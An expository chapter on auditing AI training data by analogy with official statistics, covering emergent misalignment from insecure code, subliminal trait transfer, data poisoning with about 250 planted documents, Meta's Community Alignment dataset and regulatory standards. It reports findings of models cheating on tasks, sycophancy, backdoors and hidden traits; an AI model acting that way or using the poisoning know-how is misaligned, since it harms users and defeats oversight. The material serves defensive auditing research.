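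Data can be consistent and still be wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took 108 models they had trained to misbehave and applied seven methods that train a model to answer consistently, for example across different wordings of a question. The methods generally reduced cheating on tasks but made models more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Africa and Mani suggest that pressure towards consistency weakens bad behaviour that varies with the wording and strengthens bad behaviour that is already stable. This explanation is not settled, because much of the improvement seems to have come just from training on the models' own answers.

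Human labels carry a similar risk. Two teams of annotators might agree on every dose because both looked it up in the same outdated handbook. Cross-labelling would give a perfect score, and the auditor would find the errors only by checking the doses against a current formulary.

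## Testing what the data do to the model

An auditor can find out whether the data are right by checking doses against a current formulary, but the developer wants to know how the model will behave after training on them. Knowing whether the data are right reveals a lot about the quality of an official statistic, but often much less about how a model will behave.

### How errors reach a statistic

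A statistic is calculated from its data by a known formula. In the earlier example of a survey of young people, 60 of the 460 who had a job or wanted one were unemployed, a rate of 13.0 percent. If the statistical office discovers that interviewers recorded five unemployed people as employed, it can correct the rate to 14.1 percent (65 ÷ 460) without repeating the survey. Recording one person in the wrong group changes the rate by about 0.2 percentage points, so a few such mistakes cause a small error.

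No such formula connects a document to a model's behaviour. Training adjusts billions of parameters in many small steps, and a document's effect depends on what the model has already learned. If 1 percent of the doses in the training data are wrong, the model might get 1 percent of doses wrong, or none, or many more.

The analogy between statistics and training data is weakest here. Quality dimensions describe the data, but an auditor cares about them mainly for what they predict about the model. Four findings published in 2025 each show a different dimension failing to make that prediction correctly.

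### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security holes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

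This effect, emergent misalignment, makes relevance an unreliable guide to what data will do to a model. An auditor judging data for a medical chatbot would have called the code irrelevant, and would probably have expected it to harm only the chatbot's programming. In a control experiment, the researchers presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Software that counts security holes would give both datasets the same score despite their different effects on the model.

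Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think narrow training strengthens an internal pattern, already present in the model, that corresponds to a bad character. In the persona study, keeping this pattern out of the model's internal activity during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to a model without any fine-tuning produced rates of up to 45.4 percent. Other researchers attribute the misalignment to the intent that the examples imply, or to the training process itself.

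The effect of training data also depends on the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, with 3,202 test items, and left out items on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is:

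(r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

A rise from 20 to 40 percent therefore scores 0.25, and a model that always misbehaves after fine-tuning scores 1. The average score over all behaviours and the same 13 datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size.

The results at those two extremes are tentative. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on general tests, so some of its bad answers may be ordinary mistakes. Qwen may have seemed immune because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture. The researchers also trained each combination only once.

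Their results also show that behaviour tests can miss a dataset's effects. On the eight questions from the original study, the dataset of insecure code scored zero on average across the models, so an auditor who asked only those questions would have cleared it. Yet the models' score for discrimination had risen by 0.18.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that never mention them, and called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

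1. Instruct a teacher to love a particular animal, such as pandas.
2. Have it continue thousands of random number sequences.
3. Delete any continuation that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining ones.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a student that learned from an ordinary teacher's numbers.

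A student model based on Qwen2.5-7B, trained on numbers from a teacher primed to favour Donald Trump, named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control.

Accuracy checks don't catch subliminal learning. A random number sequence has no wrong continuation, so an expert could check all 10,000 examples and find no errors. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the trait-carrying teacher's numbers from the control's, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

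Subliminal learning is also unreliable. Ministral-8B showed almost none of it, and Qwen student models became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that favored those animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappears when training updates all of a model's parameters. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that takes less computation because it trains a small add-on, and only for some sizes of add-on.

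Nief and colleagues also found that the student's instructions matter. In one test, a student named wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers when given the opening instructions used in training, and in 0.9 percent when given different ones. This is reassuring for a developer whose product will use different instructions, but an auditor who tests with the wrong instructions will miss the effect.

However, "artifact" may be too dismissive. Cloud and colleagues proved that a sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. That does not guarantee a visible change in behaviour, so the proof is consistent with the failed transfers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of more complicated traits, including a tendency to cheat on tasks, but again only with the right set-up.

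Preference data can also transmit a model's traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden preference scored a student model's answers, and the preference passed to the student through the scores in 17 of 48 experiments. Traits can also pass through the choice of which records to keep, according to work cited in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026). Because the content of the data doesn't reveal these traits, the auditor's best clue is the provenance record, which should name every model that wrote, scored or selected the examples.

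### A few hundred documents in a billion

Anyone can put text on the web, so a corpus may contain pages written to manipulate models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to test whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, as many researchers had assumed. That requirement would protect large models, because they learn from more text.

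At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough to give the model a hidden fault and 100 were not, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. In the main experiment the fault only made a model write nonsense in particular circumstances, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a fault. Even so, the result means that training data from the web cannot meet the security dimension, which covers unauthorised changes to data. Nobody can control changes to the web the way a statistical office controls changes to its files, and an auditor is unlikely to find so few documents by reading.

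Suppose that 250 of a billion documents are bad, so that the share of bad documents p is 0.00000025. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

For a sample of one million documents, np is 0.25 and the chance is about 22 percent. A 95 percent chance requires an np of about 3, which means sampling 12 million documents. At one minute each, reading them would take one person 200,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work.

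A sample of 12 million documents is large enough only if readers recognise every bad document they see. If they miss half of them, the sample has to double to 24 million. Samples of one or two thousand documents, which are enough to estimate an ordinary error rate, are far too small here.

A clean result is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an auditor reads a million random documents and finds nothing, the 95 percent upper limit is about three bad documents per million. In a corpus of a billion documents, that allows for 3,000, which is 12 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. An auditor who knew where to look could read far fewer. If all 250 were on one site with 100,000 pages, reading about 1,200 of its pages at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

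If a percentage is calculated from a billion records, 250 bad ones could change it by at most 0.000025 points. But the share of bad data is a poor guide to the harm from hidden faults in a model. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a set of bad ones can strengthen the bad examples' effect. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), the researchers trained 36 pairs of models on bad data, with the models in each pair differing only in one training setting. The attack succeeded 16 times, always with the same choice of setting.

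The share of corrupted text still matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. This loss was roughly proportional to a power of the corrupted share. If the exponent were 1.5, for instance, doubling the share would make the loss about 2.8 times as large. An error rate is therefore still useful for judging damage to general quality. But the exponent changed with the size of the model and the stage of training, so a developer can't assume that one model's exponent applies to another.

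### Bad text that helps

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan to the pretraining data of models with a billion parameters. 4chan is an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, and an auditor would give it the lowest possible grade for credibility. The researchers kept the amount of clean web text constant and raised 4chan's share of the data from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points.

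Unsurprisingly, the models trained on more forum text usually wrote more toxic text. The researchers then tried to correct the models, mainly by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table compares the model trained without forum posts with the one trained on 10 percent forum posts. An automatic tool rated toxicity from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better for both.

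| Correction | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% forum posts | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

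Weak steering gives a more useful comparison than the 2.6, the most striking figure, because the strong steering that produced it also damages the model's language. With forum posts in the training data, weak steering brought toxicity below the level strong steering achieved with clean data, and it reduced general quality much less.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other concepts. Otherwise the representations overlap, and suppressing toxicity disturbs unrelated concepts too. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with forum posts than from that of a model trained without them.

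The benefit depends on what the developer does after training. The forum posts hardly improved the results of fine-tuning on good answers, and without any correction they would have made the released model worse. When they made up more than 10 percent of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again. The researchers also report that, on 200 prompts designed to trick the model, the strongly steered model failed 38.5 percent of the time with forum posts in its training data and 46 percent without them. With so few prompts, that difference could easily be chance.

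An earlier paper, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), trained 28 models and found that filtering out toxic text reduced the risk of toxic output but also worsened performance on standard tests. It concluded that no single filter suits every purpose. The forum experiment goes further, because it found that removing toxic text can make a developer's final product more toxic.

### Training with and without a source

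All of these results came from training models on different data and comparing their behaviour. An auditor could do the same, and judge a source by its effect on behaviour instead of by its content. This is usually called ablation, and the filtering of hazardous biology described earlier was one example.

For the pharmacists' forum, the auditor would train two models that differ only in whether their data include the forum's posts, then ask both for doses they have no sound basis for giving. Training involves chance, so each version needs several runs. Suppose that three models trained with the posts make up a dose in 24, 27 and 30 percent of their answers, and three trained without them do so in 18, 20 and 22 percent. The averages differ by 7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 13 points. Six runs would barely be enough to show that the posts increase made-up doses,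 and too few to measure the increase precisely.

The cost depends on the size of the model. Li and colleagues trained two models on each of their six mixtures, and each run took less than 12 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The total was at most 2,304 chip-hours, which would cost about $7,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Mohri and colleagues use the standard approximation that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as much text, would therefore need 10,000 times the computing, and the same experiment would cost about $70 million.

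Removing one source at a time can also mislead. If two medical sites both copied their doses from the same outdated handbook, removing either one might change nothing, and the auditor would wrongly clear both. Testing every combination of sources solves this but requires many more training runs. For GPT-3's five sources, leaving out each one in turn takes six runs, including one with the full data, while testing every combination takes 31.

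Ablation takes less compute for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data, because the datasets are small and the model is already pretrained. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models 104 times to test 13 datasets, not counting the controls. The auditor should then test behaviour well outside the subject of the data, since questions about programming would not have revealed emergent misalignment.

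### Do small models predict large ones?

Because large ablations cost so much, researchers usually run them on smaller proxy models and assume that the ranking of datasets will hold at full size. The ranking sometimes reverses, as it did when Mohri and colleagues tested web filters. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on four of the five filtered versions than on the full text, with no sign that more training would change this. From 330 million parameters upwards, the full text did best after enough training, so an auditor with only the small model would have recommended the wrong dataset.

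Even documents with their words in random order can help a larger model. When Mohri and colleagues added such documents to the training data, their smallest model got worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better than it did without them. The exception was the largest amount of scrambled text, for which they stopped training too early to tell. They suggest that a larger model can still learn something from which words occur together.

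By contrast, the number of planted documents needed to create a hidden fault stayed about the same as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Later work suggests that model size matters more after fine-tuning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that poisoning had a similar effect on pretrained models of different sizes, but the share of the effect that survived fine-tuning fell from about 40 percent in the smallest to under 15 percent in larger ones.

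Results from a single proxy model are therefore weak evidence. The auditor should ask for results at three or more model sizes and check how the effect changes with size. If a source does less harm as models grow, the smallest model's results overstate the harm to larger ones. If the better option changes as models grow, as it did for filtering, the auditor needs results from models larger than the size at which it changes. Leading models are far larger than any in these experiments, so the auditor will always have to extrapolate to some extent.

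### Estimating the influence of one document

A cheaper idea is to train the model once and calculate what would have happened without a particular document. Researchers call this data attribution. For an average, the calculation is exact: removing one value x from n values changes the mean by (mean − x) ÷ (n − 1). For a model, the usual approach is an approximation. Halder and colleagues derive a version for a small share ε of bad data:

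change in parameters ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × g

Here g is the difference between the directions in which the bad data and the clean data push the parameters. H describes how steeply the training error rises when the parameters move away from their best values. If the error rises steeply in some direction, the bad data can't move the parameters far that way.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H is a table with 49 billion billion entries, so software has to approximate it. A more basic difficulty is that the formula assumes smooth behaviour near a best solution. Halder and colleagues prove that under this assumption, doubling a small share of bad data should quadruple the loss of quality, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. In the models they trained, the exponent was not a whole number. The approximation therefore misses something about real pretraining, though its estimates for individual documents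 may still be useful.

Attribution could also fail when an auditor needs to find documents that cause a fault only as a group. If 250 planted documents create a fault and 100 don't, a model trained on 249 would probably have the fault too, so each document's individual influence is close to zero. Since the estimates are also unstable when training has several stages, attribution is at present better for suggesting which documents to read than for clearing a dataset.

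*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find a hidden trait without examining documents. If a suspect teacher model generated datasets for several tasks, the auditor fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and compares the parameter changes. Skills should vary with the task, but a trait that the teacher puts into every dataset should appear in every parameter change to about the same degree.

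The researchers measure this for any direction of change by dividing its variance across the datasets by the square of its mean. Suppose four datasets move a model by 8, 2, 5 and 1 units toward programming skill, and by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 units toward loving owls. The ratio is 0.47 for programming and 0.005 for owls. The change toward loving owls is smaller on average but much more consistent, so the method can pick it out. The auditor then exaggerates that change in a model and reads its answers. In the experiments, these models began to mention the hidden animal in replies about other things.

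This method is promising because the auditor does not have to know what to look for, but Egan and colleagues tested it on animal preferences, not on a tendency to deceive. The calculation always returns a direction, even if no trait exists, so a person still has to interpret that direction. The method also requires several datasets from the same teacher and a separate fine-tuning run for each.

### Automated quality scores

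Testing documents by training models on them is too slow when there are billions to choose from, so developers often have a model score each document and keep the best. The scores often cover aspects of quality familiar to statisticians, such as accuracy and completeness, but they may not predict how useful a document is for training.

In *Learning from the Best, Differently*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an OpenAI model to rate a sample of documents from 0 to 5 on 11 aspects, including grammar, factual accuracy and educational value. Many of the ratings were correlated, so the researchers converted them into a few statistically independent scores. They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens chosen in different ways. The table shows each method's average across the five test results they list.

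| How the researchers chose the text | Average test result |
|---|---|
| At random from everything | 63.2% |
| Highest average over four independent scores | 60.0% |
| At random from the best 700 billion tokens by that average | 62.3% |
| Highest on each of the four scores separately | 66.3% |

The text with the highest average score made the worst training set of the four. He and colleagues attribute this to the top documents resembling one another, which gave the model less variety. In the statisticians' terms, selecting strictly for accuracy had reduced coverage. The averages printed in the paper differ a little from these and put the third method slightly above random choice, but the top-scored text comes last in both sets of figures.

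Selecting the best documents on each score separately worked best, which fits the practice in official statistics of reporting quality dimensions separately rather than combining them into a single grade. However, the tests measured general ability in models of one size and did not measure alignment. An admission of ignorance would probably score badly for completeness and depth of knowledge, so filtering by these scores could remove examples that a cautious medical chatbot needs.

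### Judging the whole result

Official statistics also has methods for assessing data by their result. When an office combines several sources, the errors in each one can interact in ways that nobody can list. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology therefore says that the net effect on quality may be best determined by "aggregate assessment methods" instead of adding up each component's effects. For some products, it also suggests comparing the result with a benchmark, or repeating the analysis with different choices to see how much the answer changes. Ablation is similar to repeating the analysis in this way.

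The advice is easier to follow for a statistic than for a chatbot. An office that combines tax records with a survey to estimate average income has one figure to check, and may have a census to check it against. A chatbot can give an unlimited number of answers, so the auditor has to sample them, and the test questions need good coverage just as a survey does. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the hidden faults appeared only in particular circumstances, so a thousand ordinary questions would probably have revealed none of them.

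Behaviour tests therefore can't replace examining the data. They can measure an effect that no reader of the data would have predicted, such as the harm from insecure code, but only if someone suspects the right source and asks the right questions. Provenance records are a good basis for deciding which sources to suspect. An auditor limited to six training runs should use them to test the sources with the worst records, particularly text that an unnamed model wrote, and the small datasets that the developer uses last.

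## Reporting the findings and choosing the auditor

By this stage the auditor has several kinds of results: a licence search, a comparison of annotators with a population, error rates, a table of conflicting labels, and perhaps the outcome of six training runs. Statistical offices usually don't give a single verdict, though a developer deciding whether to use the data would probably prefer one.

### Why offices avoid a single score

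A statistical quality report describes a data product one dimension at a time. European statistical offices fill in a common template with headings such as relevance, accuracy, timeliness and coherence. Some reports instead concentrate on a known weakness. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has had trouble getting people to answer its Labour Force Survey, so the *Labour Force Survey quality update* (2026) covers response rates, the characteristics of the people who responded, and the effect of recent changes on the figures.

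The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation assesses economic statistics with indicators grouped under four headings: resources and plans, data sources, methods, and quality assurance. It reports the indicators that explain its judgement and does not intend to "score and rate" statistics against them.

One reason to avoid a total score is that it depends on weights somebody has to choose. Suppose an assessor scores two medical datasets out of ten. The first gets 9 for relevance and 5 for accuracy, and the second gets 5 and 8. With equal weights, the first dataset wins by 7 to 6.5. If accuracy counts three times as much as relevance, the second wins by 7.25 to 6. A total can also let a strength hide a fatal weakness, as when a dataset with excellent documentation contains wrong drug doses.

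Separate findings do leave more work for the reader. A developer choosing among 500 datasets might sensibly use a score to make a shortlist, but should read the separate findings for a dataset before training on it.

### A short report on Community Alignment

The table below is a quality report on Community Alignment, the preference dataset that Meta released in 2025. The facts come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The report uses one of the three alignment purposes defined earlier, that a model should reflect a public's values.

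| Heading | Finding |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The model's answers should reflect the values of adults in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. |
| Provenance | A labelling company recruited 3,603 people, who made 233,319 comparisons in two waves during 2025. One model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote all the answers. |
| Coverage | Meta aimed to match users of generative AI, not all adults. Older people and people with little education are scarce, and everyone had to know some English. |
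| Accuracy | Meta removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. The checks tested attention, not whether people would make the same choice again. |
| Coherence | Annotators in every country had the same instructions. The first comparison in each conversation offered a different mix of answers from later ones. |
| Known effect on models | Meta's way of producing varied answers helps models learn varied preferences. The experiments that showed this did not use the annotators' choices. |
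| Unknown | How far the annotators' preferences differ from those of each country's public, and how stable they are. |

A full report would add the licence and the terms on which annotators agreed to take part.

Coverage is the main weakness for this purpose. In India, 74 percent of the annotators were under 35 and 69 percent were men. In France, half had started or finished a graduate degree. The labelling company could usually invite the right mix of people, but too few from some groups took part, so much of the problem was, in survey terms, non-response. People over 55 found the software so difficult that they needed help by live video call.

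Meta recruited more people from the missing groups and selected a balanced subset of 2,215 annotators, matched to target figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The matching did little to balance other characteristics. Among the American annotators, the share with at least some graduate education was 41.7 percent in the full dataset and 41.4 percent in the subset. Their lean to the left grew slightly. In the full dataset, 32.8 percent placed themselves left of centre and 16.8 percent right of centre, compared with 33.7 and 14.5 percent in the subset. Meta did not try to match politics, and it warns users not to treat the subset as fully representative.

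The representative samples of 15,000 people mentioned in the paper's abstract come from a separate survey by the polling company YouGov, so a hurried reader might think the data are better than they are. People in that survey chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, drawn from a set of 60. An auditor could put the same 60 requests to the annotators and use YouGov's results as a benchmark for estimating the data defect correlation. That would be better evidence than any comparison of ages and genders, although YouGov's sample may also have errors.

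The topics are limited too. Meta had a model draft the fixed questions that many annotators answered, and told it to avoid politics, physical and mental health, hate speech and misinformation, among other subjects. Annotators could raise politics or religion in their own questions, but usually only one person judged each set of answers to those questions. The dataset is therefore much better for studying how Italians disagree about travel advice than about abortion.

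The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the number of removals suggests. During training, each annotator completed ten tasks, and 9.4 percent of all tasks were attention tests. In one test, only one of the four answers was the school essay the user had requested, and the others included a recipe and a joke. Meta removed anyone who failed two tests, but the average annotator saw only about one. If the tests were assigned at random, about three quarters of annotators saw fewer than two, so they could not have failed two. Meta also had people read the reasons annotators gave for their choices, which is probably a better check.

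An auditor assessing coherence should note that the second wave of annotators came mainly from groups the first had missed, so a difference between spring and autumn may reflect different people rather than changed opinions. The paper also gives two figures for the share of comparisons with a written explanation, 44 percent for the whole dataset and 28 percent for the main phase of collection. Both may be right, but users need to know which comparisons each covers.

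The evidence about effects on models is indirect. Meta's researchers trained models on answers to questions from PRISM, the older preference dataset, and varied how those answers were produced. In one test, they trained a small Llama model to favour traditional values and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with the original model's. GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers more traditional 49 percent of the time when the training answers came from one model in the usual way, 56 percent when they came from PRISM's 21 models, and 81 percent when the researchers had one model write deliberately varied answers. This is good evidence for the method, but GPT-4o also chose the preferred answers for training, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from the people in Community Alignment.

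The dataset is suitable for research on how people's views on everyday advice differ. It is poorly suited to estimating what share of a country's public prefers one kind of answer, and it contains too little about medicines to train a chatbot when to answer "I don't know".

This list of faults is long partly because the dataset is well documented. Anthropic's older HH-RLHF has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, an average of about 1,470 each, but the data don't identify who made which choice, so an auditor can't tell whether a handful of annotators supplied most of them. A report on HH-RLHF might list fewer faults only because there is less to check.

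### What laws and standards require

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training data for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

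Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, matched nine quality dimensions to the AI Act and to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Most had a basis in both, but for timeliness and accessibility they listed provisions only in the GDPR. The two laws can also be in tension, because the AI Act requires complete datasets while the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary.

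Article 10 ties data quality to a purpose, much as the statisticians do. Suppose a developer states that its hiring model should not rank applicants lower because they took time off to raise children. An auditor could then ask whether the training data include enough such applicants, and whether past recruiters marked them down. But a general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, and it has too many uses for one intended purpose to determine what its data should contain.

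For general-purpose models, the Act instead requires developers to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template covers the types of data, their approximate size and the main sources, including the most heavily used websites. A newspaper can use this to find out whether a developer crawled its site. The summary contains no error rates or annotation guides, so readers can't use it to judge whether the data suit an alignment purpose.

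Standards are more detailed, but they don't specify which behaviour the data should teach. The international series ISO/IEC 5259 covers data quality for machine learning. Its fourth part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), describes a process that runs from setting data requirements to retiring the data, and covers labelling and reinforcement learning. European standards bodies adopted it without changes in 2025. An auditor could use it to check whether a developer has a sound procedure for collecting preferences, but the developer could follow the procedure perfectly and still collect preferences for flattery.

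In 2026, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published formulas for 18 metrics covering basic quality, usability, fairness and privacy (Markovic, 2026, *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*). ETSI's working group tried them on sensor readings from aircraft engines and on US census records. In the census data, about 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women earned more than $50,000 a year, a gap that ETSI treats as a warning sign of bias.

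That gap could be an accurate record of what people earned. An economist studying unequal pay would need it, while a developer building a hiring model would want to keep the model from learning it. The formula gives the same result for both, so the metric doesn't show whether the data are fit for either purpose. According to CADE's *ETSI publishes framework to measure data quality for AI and digital systems*, the trial showed that different applications need different metrics and weights. Yet ETSI's free software can combine all 18 metrics into one score.

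The Japanese AI Safety Institute takes a broader view in its *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026). The guidebook's principles include knowing the users, making data fit for purpose, weighing quality against cost, and accepting that some errors will occur. It recommends particular care with provenance, representativeness and bias in high-risk uses, and its process includes evaluating the system's output. The guidebook is not binding, and following it does not guarantee compliance with any law or standard.

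| Rule or standard | Status | Could it answer an alignment question? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly, if the developer states the intended behaviour |
| AI Act, public summary | Binding for general-purpose models | No: it describes sources, not what they teach |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Voluntary | Partly: it offers a process but no target behaviour |
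| ETSI's 18 metrics | Voluntary | No, though the label-quality metric could supply evidence |
| Japan AISI's guidebook | Voluntary | Partly: it covers purpose and output but sets no pass mark |

A developer could follow all five and still not know whether its data teach a model to admit ignorance about medicines. The auditor also has to specify the alignment purpose, measure how relevant the data are to it, and test the trained model.

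### What practitioners check

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 185 people in the EU who work on machine learning, from data labellers to managers. Recruitment began in November 2024. To address data quality, 66 percent said they fill in missing values, 54 percent match the data to the project's goals, and 50 percent verify accuracy. The most common problems were missing values (43 percent) and poor documentation (41 percent).

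These answers describe work with tables more than work with text. A program can flag a customer record that lacks a birth date because the record has a fixed list of fields, which a forum post does not. A corpus more often lacks a whole kind of text, such as admissions of ignorance, and a check for empty fields won't detect that.

The respondents' main reason for dealing with data quality, mentioned by 68 percent, was that it might affect measures of model performance. This is sensible, but faults that no test measures may then get little attention. If developers test a medical chatbot only on whether it gives correct doses, they have little reason to check whether its training data lacks examples of admitting ignorance.

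People who worked with legal teams were aware of an average of 3.8 aspects of handling personal data, compared with 1.9 for those who didn't. Wang and colleagues consider such collaboration transformative, but their survey can't show that it caused the difference, because hospitals and large companies tend to have both more lawyers and stricter rules.

The sample also has a coverage problem. The researchers sent the survey to their contacts, asked them to pass it on, and posted it in online groups. Nearly 30 percent of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The published intervals, such as 59 to 72 percent for filling in missing values, do not account for this gap in coverage, so the survey is better evidence that these problems are common than of their exact frequency.

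### A label that someone else can remove

An audit is more convincing if the organisation under review can't control the verdict. Official statistics have several such protections. Laws make statistical offices independent of ministers, and European offices undergo peer review, in which outside experts publish recommendations and the office publishes its response. In the UK, a regulator can also remove a quality label.

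The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Suspension and cancellation of accreditation* explains how statistics can lose the label "accredited official statistics". Under a 2007 law, the regulator decides whether statistics meet the UK's Code of Practice. If they fall far short, it suspends the label when the producer can fix the problem within 12 months, and otherwise cancels it. For example, it cancelled the label for the 2021 census figures on gender identity because of uncertainty about how people had responded to the question. A producer can ask the regulator to remove the label but can't remove it itself, even when the producer has valid concerns about the statistics.

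The Labour Force Survey is the most prominent recent case. It is the main source for the UK's employment and unemployment figures, and its response rates had fallen so far that the regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), removed the label from the estimates in November 2023. By December 2024, 14 other statistics that rely on the survey or on the related Annual Population Survey had also lost their labels, according to *OSR's statement on the Labour Force Survey derived estimates*. Their subjects ranged from trade unions to smoking.

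ONS then resumed in-person interviews, paid respondents more, hired interviewers and updated the survey's weights. In *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs*, McKeown and Woolford (2026) told the regulator in August that response had returned to about its pre-pandemic level. ONS still decided not to ask for the label back, because it wants to replace the survey with a new, mostly online one.

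In response, the regulator changed the suspension to a cancellation. The letter *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford* lists 20 sets of statistics, 13 of them from bodies other than ONS. It exempts regional figures on household income because the survey is only one of several sources for them.

An auditor of training data could copy this method of tracing a fault from a source to everything built on it. If a popular dataset contained thousands of wrong doses, a regulator with good provenance records could list every model that used it. The regulator could also exempt models for which the dataset was a minor source, if tests showed no harm. Such an exemption would need more evidence than the one for household income, because a small source can have a large effect on a model.

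The case also shows that users need the separate findings as well as the label. The suspension lasted nearly three years, although the rules provide for 12 months, and the label was finally cancelled when the survey was improving. Humpherson states that the cancellation does not reflect concerns about the quality of the statistics. Someone who knew only that the label had gone from suspended to cancelled would wrongly conclude that the figures had got worse.

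*Building a clearer picture of the labour market by integrating survey and administrative data* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes early ONS research that links a labour market survey to payroll records to find out whether people with jobs respond at different rates from people without. ONS published the research in September 2026, before deciding whether the method is good enough for official figures. ONS advises users to consult administrative data on changes in employment.

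An increase in label withdrawals is not necessarily a bad sign. The Office for Statistics Regulation argues in *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) that the recent increase shows that both it and the producers take the Code seriously. The regulator has an interest in that explanation, and a rise in faults would also lead to more withdrawals. But a system in which no product ever lost its label would deserve more suspicion.

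The UK's arrangement also has a weakness, because ONS and its regulator are both parts of the UK Statistics Authority and so are not fully separate. A parliamentary committee provided a further check. Independent scrutiny did not prevent the problems at ONS, but it made them harder to hide. UK Parliament's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026) reports that the Authority agreed in November 2026 that organisational culture had been a significant factor in those problems.

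### Auditing data that nobody else can see

A developer that audits its own secret data has none of these checks. It can choose the purpose, the sample and the reviewers and then publish only favourable results. Even an honest team may hesitate to report a fault that would delay a product.

Self-assessment still has advantages. The developer's staff know how the data was produced, and they can examine text that privacy or copyright prevents them from sharing. ONS also assesses its own surveys, and in 2024 it asked the regulator to suspend the label for the Annual Population Survey figures. Unlike a developer's self-assessment, though, a statistical office's goes to an outside regulator that can act on it.

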